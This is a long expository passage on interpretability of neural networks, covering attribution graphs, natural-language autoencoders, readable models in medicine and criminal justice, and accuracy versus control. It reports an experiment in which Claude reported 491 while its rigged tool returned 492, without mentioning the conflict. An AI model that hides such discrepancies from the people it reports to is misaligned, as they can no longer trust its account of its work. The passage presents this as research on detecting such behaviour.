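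Ameisen and colleagues prove that the last-digit path needs a middle step. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect "the sum is 5" directly from two digits. It would add a score f for the first digit to a score g for the second. To recognise 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) must exceed the threshold. But the same four scores are used for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those wrong pairs must exceed it too. The model instead uses features that work like entries in an addition table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Later features combine all the entries that lead to the same final digit.

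Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. So the graph correctly predicted which path would break, but not always the resulting answer. When the researchers suppressed the table entry itself, the answers spread over a range of about five numbers, roughly what an estimate without a last digit should give.

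Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for that conversation had the same features as before and none that corresponded to carrying. The model had learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors in training, but it had learned to describe addition from people's descriptions. Its account is partly right, since the table entry does combine 6 and 9, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of suppressing a feature.

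The model also used the table entry outside arithmetic problems. The entry was active just before the model predicted the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the table entry with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

### Agreement from other groups

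Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters. In May 2025, the company released software for making attribution graphs of open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), these graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

Evidence from other methods supports both examples. Arora and colleagues, who found neurons to be as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, traced the city-to-state-to-capital task through neurons. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as identifying a city's state, and altering those neurons changed the model's answers. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who had already described a "bag of heuristics" in which neurons respond to rough sizes and last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent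 numbers and described addition as something like reading several clocks, each with a different number of hours. These accounts of addition differ in what they treat as the basic parts, but in all of them the model combines rough size with remainders.

### What the graphs leave out

The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A trained researcher can sometimes spot a key step within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one or two hours, but interventions take additional time. At that rate, analyzing graphs for every token of a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or three to six months of full-time work. AI agents could shorten this, as they already write the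 neuron labels in Tigges and colleagues' work, but faster labelling wouldn't add the parts of the mechanism that the graphs miss.

Error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained, account for part of what is missing. In one sample graph, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from parts the researchers could interpret, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because the losses compound. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each step, two steps leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% explained.

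The errors tend to be worst on unusual inputs, which are often the ones people want explained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

Attention causes a different gap, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. This gap matters more for multiple-choice questions. If the model is asked when World War II ended and option B is 1945, it answers "B". The graph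 traces this answer to a feature that is active at the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A bank that asked a model to choose between "A: approve" and "B: refuse" could run into the same problem.

Graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model invents a fact about someone it has barely read about, this may be partly because these features were inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Someone who didn't already suspect that such features mattered would have to search through millions of inactive ones.

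For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that it was safe.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Pruning leaves a set of parts that seems to account for an output. A better explanation might be the smallest such set, which researchers call a minimal circuit. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, pruned with the default settings, had 55 nodes. These can form about 36 million billion sets, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need over a year to try them all. With less pruning, the graph for the same prompt had 236 nodes and about 10⁷¹ possible sets.

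Removing one part at a time is much faster, but can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a network still produces an output as long as it keeps either part P or both Q and R. A program that removes P first can't then remove Q or R, so it reports a circuit made of Q and R without showing that P alone would be enough.

A cleverer search probably can't avoid this problem in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that, under many definitions of a circuit, finding a minimal circuit in a network of ordinary neuron layers is NP-hard. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems. Many versions of the task stay hard even if the network or the circuit is limited in certain ways, or if an approximate answer is good enough.

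These results cover the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest goals that a program can reach quickly. But a pruned graph that passes its intervention tests may be neither the smallest explanation nor the only one. In the Dallas example, there was a direct path to "Austin" as well as one through Texas.

### Turning activations into sentences

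Graphs need expert readers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to produce the explanation as ordinary text. They start with two copies of a language model. One receives an activation pattern h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards both for a small reconstruction error:

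|h − rebuilt h|²

A good description must therefore contain information about the activations. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Always guessing the average activation would recover 0%.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could have learned a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

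In an earlier experiment on rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the next line with "rabbit", and they found "rabbit" features active before that line began. When researchers repeated the experiment with the new method on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the method's descriptions also mentioned a rabbit at that point. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, rebuilt the activations from the edited description and added the difference to the model. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

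The method has also helped researchers find the causes of real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

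In another case, they told the model to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question. An attribution graph provided a separate check and supported this hypothesis. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

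The descriptions need such checks because they often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, they included a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. But the researchers could measure reliability only for claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. They have no comparable record for checking a claim that the model "suspects a test". Because a language model writes these descriptions, a false one can sound as convincing as a true one.

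### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for a particular kind of information inside Claude models: concepts the model could name if the occasion arose. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations changes the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages these slopes over 1,000 texts:

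J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's own last step gives a ranked list of words. J is a slope averaged over many texts, because the slope from a single text would mix the general tendency to name a concept with how that text uses the concept.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. To test whether such patterns affect the model's answers, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer", and the model answered "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "rugby".

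Such patterns account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, yet they largely control what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's representation into the part the lens captures, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the captured part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Swapping the lens's own patterns did so in 88% of trials. The researchers compare this small shared store to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, the theory that the brain makes a few pieces of information available to many processes at once. In Anthropic's example, the model can use "France" to get to the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the store, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but did much worse at complex reasoning.

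This makes the lens useful for intermediate steps in reasoning but less useful for automatic processing. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear among the lens's top words. It appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech, though the model had used the information in both cases. So if a model refused a loan and "debts" were missing from the lens, debts could still have played a part. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

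Some outsiders have examined this work. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache exchanged questions with Anthropic before the paper was final, as they explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It adds that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

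### From one trace to a general rule

An attribution graph takes its attention patterns and error nodes from one prompt, and a new prompt changes both, so the graph's arrows are reliable only for the original prompt and others close to it. The same limit applied to the bank's network, because the effect of extra debt depended on which neurons were active for each applicant.

The features also change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some contexts, and larger dictionaries made the features even narrower. Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned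 graphs. Two graphs with different features may therefore describe the same mechanism, and someone has to recognize this manually.

A mechanism found in one case may also be absent from the next. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder missed the plan, and the graphs don't show which.

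Researchers can instead ignore individual prompts and study the fixed weights between features. But a strong connection between two features does nothing if they are never active together. To avoid this problem for addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and so on, a rule that covers many problems.

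The researchers could do this for addition because they could run every problem and see exactly when each feature was active. Even with addition, they had at first judged the entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" from ordinary texts and thought it meant "the sum ends in 5". Researchers can't run every loan application or medical question, because no complete list of them exists.

The Dallas graph suggests the rule "find the state, then name its capital", and the Oakland prompt fits it. But earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found that models don't always take both steps. To learn how often the rule holds, researchers would have to replace the state in prompts about hundreds of cities and count how many answers change to the new state's capital.

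## Using a model people can read instead

The methods described so far try to explain a finished network. Another option is to train and use a readable model instead, one whose whole calculation a person can follow. American medical researchers faced this choice in the 1990s. Their most accurate models for predicting deaths from pneumonia were neural networks, but they decided these were too risky to use on patients.

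### Why asthma patients looked safe

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to identify low-risk pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), they trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. One was a neural network with about 600 parameters. Another was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, as the last layer of the bank's network does.

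*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares models by their AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. On one pneumonia dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the dataset that Cooper and colleagues used, the networks were ahead by only about 0.02.

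Another of the models was a list of rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept their death rate low.

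The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, because they were trained on the same data. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment and so looked safe. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

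It is hard to say how much accuracy this caution sacrificed. Cooper and colleagues counted the deaths among the patients each model ranked as safest. Among the safest 30%, the death rate was below 1.5% for every model, and for groups of 10% to 60% of all patients, the models' rates were within one percentage point of one another. A one-point difference is large when the death rate is only 1.5%, but the study was too small to establish such differences. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a difference between logistic regression and another model would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the model and group size.

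The rules also missed some of the danger. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that patients with chest pain or heart disease looked safe for similar reasons. He believes the neural network had learned this pattern, but the rule list had not, so nobody noticed it until he trained a different kind of readable model years later. A readable model shows people only what it has learned, and a network trained on the same data may have learned more.

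### Reading an additive model

The later model was a generalized additive model. It draws a separate curve for each input, reads a risk score off each curve and adds up the scores:

log-odds of death = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers a few pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from their separate effects added together. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 pairs, and the training program selected those pairs from 1,035 possible ones.

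An average risk of about 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If everything else about the patient is average, the total is at least −0.85, a risk of about 30% or more. The model computes the fever's contribution as part of its prediction, so people don't need LIME or SHAP to estimate it.

A doctor can also delete the asthma curve or redraw it. But deleting it doesn't show the true risk for an asthma patient who stays at home, because the data cover only patients in hospital. Some of the effect may also remain in other curves, such as the one for wheezing. Whether the curve is wrong depends on who uses it. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited model suits a health insurer that wants to forecast deaths under the usual treatment, but a hospital would need to repair it before using it to choose the treatment.

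Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which discharged patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

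The last two are hard to read because they combine many decision trees, each a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages trees grown separately, while in boosting each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The additive model with pairs beat both on pneumonia and came within 0.0002 of the best on the other task. The table has no neural network, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put the old network at about 0.86, roughly level with the additive model.

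Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression on pneumonia came from a difference in their inputs. Doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges for logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The model for the second task has 4,456 terms. Looking at each for one minute would take 74 hours, so Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they matter for a given patient. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mostly because of many recent hospital stays. Going from the average risk of 8.91% to 93% takes an increase of 4.95 in log-odds, and this patient's six largest terms add up to 1.49. A short list of the main reasons therefore covers only about 30% of the increase, even though every term is readable.

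### Breiman's case for prediction

Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, made the best-known case for choosing the accurate model in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He thought most statisticians began with a simple formula for how nature produces the data, fitted it and then drew conclusions from its weights, even if it predicted poorly. But if a formula predicts poorly, we can learn little about the world from its weights, however easy they are to read. Breiman advised finding the model that predicts best and then studying it to learn about the data.

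He also reported how much less accurate the readable model was. On a dataset of printed letters, a single decision tree got 12.4% wrong and a random forest 3.4%. On a diabetes dataset, the error rates were closer, at 25.3% and 24.2%.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim applies mainly to tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones once the data is well prepared. She also thinks many comparisons are unfair because they compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a recent neural network.

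The older methods build a tree one question at a time, always choosing the question that helps most at that moment. This can fail on the task from networks A and B, which is to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Checking only x1 doesn't help, because half the answers are 1 whether x1 is on or off, and the same is true of x2. So an older method may stop or pick an irrelevant input, even though a tree that checks x1 and then x2 is always right. Newer methods search for the best whole tree. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a talk by Rudin, says that earlier researchers mistook the limits of their algorithms for the limits of readable models.

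Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where changing the algorithm on a fixed dataset changed accuracy by at most 1%. When engineers could follow the model, they found errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data was produced. Correcting these raised accuracy by more than changing the algorithm did.

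### When many models fit equally well

Rudin's general argument starts from an observation by Breiman. Suppose someone wants to predict an outcome using 5 of 30 available inputs. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of them may lead to almost equally accurate formulas. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

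Several equally good formulas can differ on which inputs matter. Breiman saw this as a reason to distrust simple models, while Rudin sees it as freedom to choose a model that people can use. Breiman wanted to learn how the world works, and an arbitrary choice among equal formulas doesn't help with that. Rudin wants people to be able to follow how a decision was made, which they can do as long as the lender or hospital actually uses the formula it shows them.

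If many models are accurate, a simple one is probably among them. For example, suppose 100 of a million possible models are simple. If 5% of all models are accurate enough and the simple ones are a typical sample, the chance that at least one simple model is accurate enough is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If only 0.01% of all models are accurate enough, that chance falls to 1%.

So it matters what makes the accurate set large, and Rudin's answer is noise. People with identical records can have different outcomes: one repays a loan and the other loses their job. Suppose that chance reverses a fraction q of the outcomes. A model that would otherwise be wrong in a fraction e of cases is then wrong in

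q + e × (1 − 2q)

If a complex model has e = 2% and a simple one has e = 10%, their error rates differ by 8 percentage points without noise. When q is 30%, their error rates are 30.8% and 34%, a difference of only 3.2 points, which a test on 1,000 people could easily miss. Noise also makes complex models more likely to learn chance patterns in the training data, which reduces their lead further.

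This fits Breiman's two datasets. Whether someone has diabetes is hard to predict from a few measurements, and the forest was barely more accurate than the tree. A printed letter is almost always clearly an A or a B, and the forest made about a quarter as many errors as the tree. The letter data was also in a table, with 16 measurements for each letter, so putting data in a table doesn't remove the conflict.

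The argument has two weak points. The simple models may not be a typical sample, because they may all lack something the task requires. And a small difference can still matter. If a bank decides on 100,000 loan applications, a difference of 3.2 percentage points means 3,200 more errors.

### Crime, credit and medical records

Courts in the United States use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that the following rules are equally accurate:

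1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time when predicting whether defendants from one Florida county would be arrested again. A formula using only age and past convictions was right about 67% of the time. Neither is very accurate, since always predicting "no arrest" would have been right about 55% of the time.

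The rules are also easier to apply correctly. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. A form with only age, sex and past offences has a 3% chance.

A credit-scoring competition had a similar result. According to INFORMS, the company FICO asked participants to predict loan defaults with black-box models and then explain those models. Rudin's team instead produced scoring systems that fit on a single slide and performed as well as the black boxes.

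A readable imitation of a complex model can match its outputs without working the same way. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that the formula used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so the formula could match the scores even if COMPAS used only those two. Rudin concludes that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. That is true of explanations of a whole model, but a statement about one decision, such as "with half the debts, you would have got the loan", can be entirely true without reproducing the model.

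In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) also imitate a network with rules. They train a small network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons on medical records. For a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the network has about 1,500 parameters. Their program then creates many sets of if-then rules, keeps those that agree most often with the network, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. It favors rule sets with fewer conditions.

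Kodavanti and colleagues report that the resulting rules often did better than rules evolved directly from the data, and sometimes better than the network, especially for patients with unusually high or low measurements. The researchers suggest that the network's outputs are more regular than the real outcomes, so the rules pick up less noise. The rules were only slightly worse when the program had no access to the original data and instead used the network's outputs for random inputs.

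These results support replacing the network with the rules more than using the rules to explain it. For some of the unusual patients, the rules are right where the network is wrong, so they don't accurately describe what the network does in those cases.

### Do people understand readable models?

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether people understand readable models better than black-box ones. They trained two readable and two black-box models on each of two problems: which Portuguese students were likely to fail, and how much houses near Seattle were worth. Participants had to predict the model's output for a given student or house and name the input that had mattered most.

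Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model, and participants did best at both tasks with the black boxes. More information sometimes confused people. Participants who saw the full diagram of a decision tree often named the input at the top as the most important, even when it was not. So a readable model can help an auditor who has time to study it without helping a teacher who glances at it.

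The study also shows how the choice of measure can hide a readable model's weakness. The readable and black-box models had similar overall accuracy, and the black boxes did better only at picking the right quarter of cases to put at the top of the list. But a school that can afford tutors for a quarter of its students needs a model that picks the right quarter.

### Patterns in images that people can't see

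An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for every pixel, and a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. Rudin acknowledges that neural networks have large advantages on images and that readability is harder to define for images.

Many tiny clues can add up. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number, on a scale where its standard deviation is 1, averages 0.03 in photographs of cats and −0.03 in photographs of dogs, and varies independently of the others. Guessing from one number is right 51.2% of the time. The sum of all 3,072 averages +92 for cats and −92 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 55, so guessing from the sum is right 95% of the time. No person could see differences this small, so if someone lowers every number in a cat photograph by 0.06, it still looks like a cat, but its sum becomes typical of a dog.

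Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real classifiers use such patterns. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Use the gradients of a trained network to change the pixels very slightly, until the network answers "cat". A person still sees a dog.
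3. Label the changed photograph "cat".
4. Train a new network only on such photographs and test it on ordinary ones.

The labels in this training set look random to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing among the ten classes would have scored 10%, and a network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3%. With larger photographs and nine classes, the new network scored 87.9% and the one trained on the originals scored 96.6%.

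In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each label with the next one on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that relied on visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs. The new network still got 43.7% of the small photographs right, so it must have learned real clues to dogs and frogs from changes people can't see.

These clues help make image classifiers accurate. When the researchers trained a network to withstand such small changes, its accuracy on ordinary small photographs fell from about 95% to 91%, nearly doubling its errors. An explanation that mentioned only ears and fur would leave out some of what the more accurate network uses. But not every misleading change contains a useful clue. Preetum Nakkiran later constructed some that fooled a network, but a new network learned nothing from them.

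In other cases, people can see a pattern only once someone points it out. INFORMS describes a widely used black-box model that predicts breast cancer years in advance from mammograms. Rudin's team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which doctors had not recognised as a warning sign. The team built a much simpler model around these differences, and it predicted nearly as well. Whether someone will develop cancer years later is also a noisy outcome, so by Rudin's own argument this was a good problem for trying a simple model.

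### Readable models of language

Text is an intermediate case because individual words carry more meaning than individual pixels. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compares how well several readable and black-box models infer a reviewer's rating from the text of the review. Less readable models generally did better, though there were exceptions.

Some readable models are too simple to handle negation. Suppose a model gives each word a score and calls a review positive if the total, including any constant, is above zero. It should accept "good" and "not bad" but reject "bad" and "not good". To accept "good" and reject "bad", it must score "good" higher than "bad". To accept "not bad" and reject "not good", it must score "bad" higher than "good", because "not" adds the same amount to both totals. No set of scores can do both. Scoring pairs of words solves this, but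 a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 1.25 billion pairs, and some meanings depend on whole paragraphs.

For language models, a more realistic goal is a neural network with fewer connections to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and forced most parameters to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand parameters was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to just a few others.

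They then gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation example, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and an attention layer carried this information to the end of the text.

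Making a model sparser without making it bigger worsened its predictions. Larger models could be both more capable and easier to read, but the team couldn't keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao told MIT Technology Review that they were at most about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Such models can't yet replace modern chatbots.

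The team also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, using small added components that translate activations between the two. Changing a readable part of the sparse model could then change the ordinary model's behaviour in the expected way, but the results were preliminary. If Cammarata is right that ordinary neurons already have clear meanings, there would be less need for sparse models, but still some, because an ordinary neuron has thousands of connections.

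### Complex algorithms that people can predict

People can sometimes predict a system's behavior well without being able to read it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that decides whether a post is about politics. The model has billions of parameters, but most people could guess its answers.

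They propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. The concept it uses must come readily to mind, the concept must be a single idea rather than a mixture of several, and the algorithm must apply it much as people do. To test this, they showed 1,250 people feeds of political posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked, without telling them anything about the algorithm. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which the algorithm would rank higher.

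Participants did best with algorithms that met all three conditions, including some based on language models. They did little better than chance when an algorithm failed any of the conditions, even if it only counted certain words. For example, a program that ranks posts by how often they contain the word "the" fits on one line, but few people would guess what it does from reading a feed it ranked.

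This is the prediction test applied to people's own guesses, so people who predict the model well on ordinary posts may still predict it badly on unusual ones. The third condition also limits how far the finding extends to expert decisions. A bank buys a model because the model judges borrowers better than the bank's staff do. Wherever the model improves on the staff's judgement, it applies the idea of a reliable borrower differently from them, so the staff will predict its decisions badly in those cases.

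### Problems that may have no simple model

Some researchers think certain problems are too complicated for any simple, accurate model. Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, argue this for quantum chemistry. Calculating exactly how electrons behave takes impossibly long for molecules with more than a few atoms, so chemists use approximate formulas. Over fifty years they have produced more than 400 formulas of one important type without converging on one that works for everything. In an analysis of 128 of these, predictions of energy kept improving, but predictions of how electrons are distributed were most accurate around 2000 and then got worse.

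Sargsyan and Hsu recommend neural networks instead and accept that these are harder to read. Their main precedent is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins using about 93 million parameters. Biologists had looked for simple rules of protein folding for decades, and they have not gotten any from AlphaFold2's success.

Sargsyan and Hsu don't claim to have proved that simple models are impossible. The theorems they cite imply that no efficient method is likely to solve every conceivable case, but real molecules and proteins are a small, orderly subset of those cases. The failure to find a simple formula in fifty years is evidence that none exists, though Rudin could answer that the 1984 tree-building methods also made readable models look worse than they were.

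A model without a simple replacement can still be partly readable. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler point out in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) that AlphaFold's design includes the known biological principle that touching parts of a protein tend to mutate together during evolution. A biologist can therefore understand what kind of evidence AlphaFold relies on, even if they can't follow how it arrives at a particular shape.

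Gambhir and colleagues also argue that traditional scientific models differ from neural networks only in size. A simulation of the universe may use only Newton's law of gravity, which fits on one line, yet physicists may still be unable to explain why one galaxy in it has a particular shape.

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, say that people face a real trade-off between accuracy and readability only if they can't have both and neither is clearly better for the purpose. They argue that specifying the purpose often settles the choice. A chemist who screens a million molecules and can check the best ten in a laboratory has little reason to give up accuracy. A hospital deciding which patients to send home can't run that kind of check, because it would learn of its mistakes only when patients died.

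## The trade-off between predictive accuracy and control

The researchers who rejected neural networks for pneumonia patients wanted to control their model as well as explain it. People often say that this kind of control makes a model less accurate. Programmers who write a program's rules by hand control what it does, but such rules predict poorly in areas such as speech and images. Letting data set the parameters gives better predictions, but developers then control only the data and the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to raise or lower.

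Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described this shift in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Engineers choose a goal, usually a set of labelled examples, and a rough network design instead of writing instructions. If the network fails on a rare kind of case, they add more examples of it. Karpathy expected many fields to face a choice between a "90% accurate model we understand" and a "99% accurate model we don't".

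He gives no data for these figures, and a tenfold difference in errors is much larger than the differences on medical and credit records, where readable models often did about as well. He also says networks offer a kind of control that ordinary programs often don't. A typical forward pass takes the same number of operations and the same memory for every input, so engineers know it will finish on time, whereas a hand-written program can get stuck in a loop.

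### Four kinds of control

Control can mean specifying what a system should do, foreseeing what it will do, correcting it when it goes wrong, or guaranteeing that it will never do a certain thing. A loan officer who writes the rule "refuse if debts exceed half of income" can do all four. The officer can foresee any decision, add an exception for students without affecting anyone else, and guarantee that nobody else over the limit will get a loan.

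Correcting the bank's small network is harder. Suppose the bank decides that it should have approved the applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 20,000. Adding 0.6 to the constant in the last layer raises that applicant's score from −0.5 to 0.1, which is enough for approval, but it raises everyone else's score too. The score of someone who earns 10,000 and owes 6,000 rises from −0.2 to 0.4, so that person also gets a loan, although the bank never reconsidered that case.

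The bank can still guarantee some of the network's decisions. If an applicant's debts are at least as large as their income, A is zero and the score is −B − 1, which is never above −1. So the network will refuse every such applicant, including those unlike any the bank has tested it on. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and it fits on one line only because the network is tiny.

A system can also be controllable in one sense but not in another. People could easily foresee what the pneumonia rule list would output, but it contained a rule about asthma that no doctor would have specified.

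### When running the program is the only way to find out

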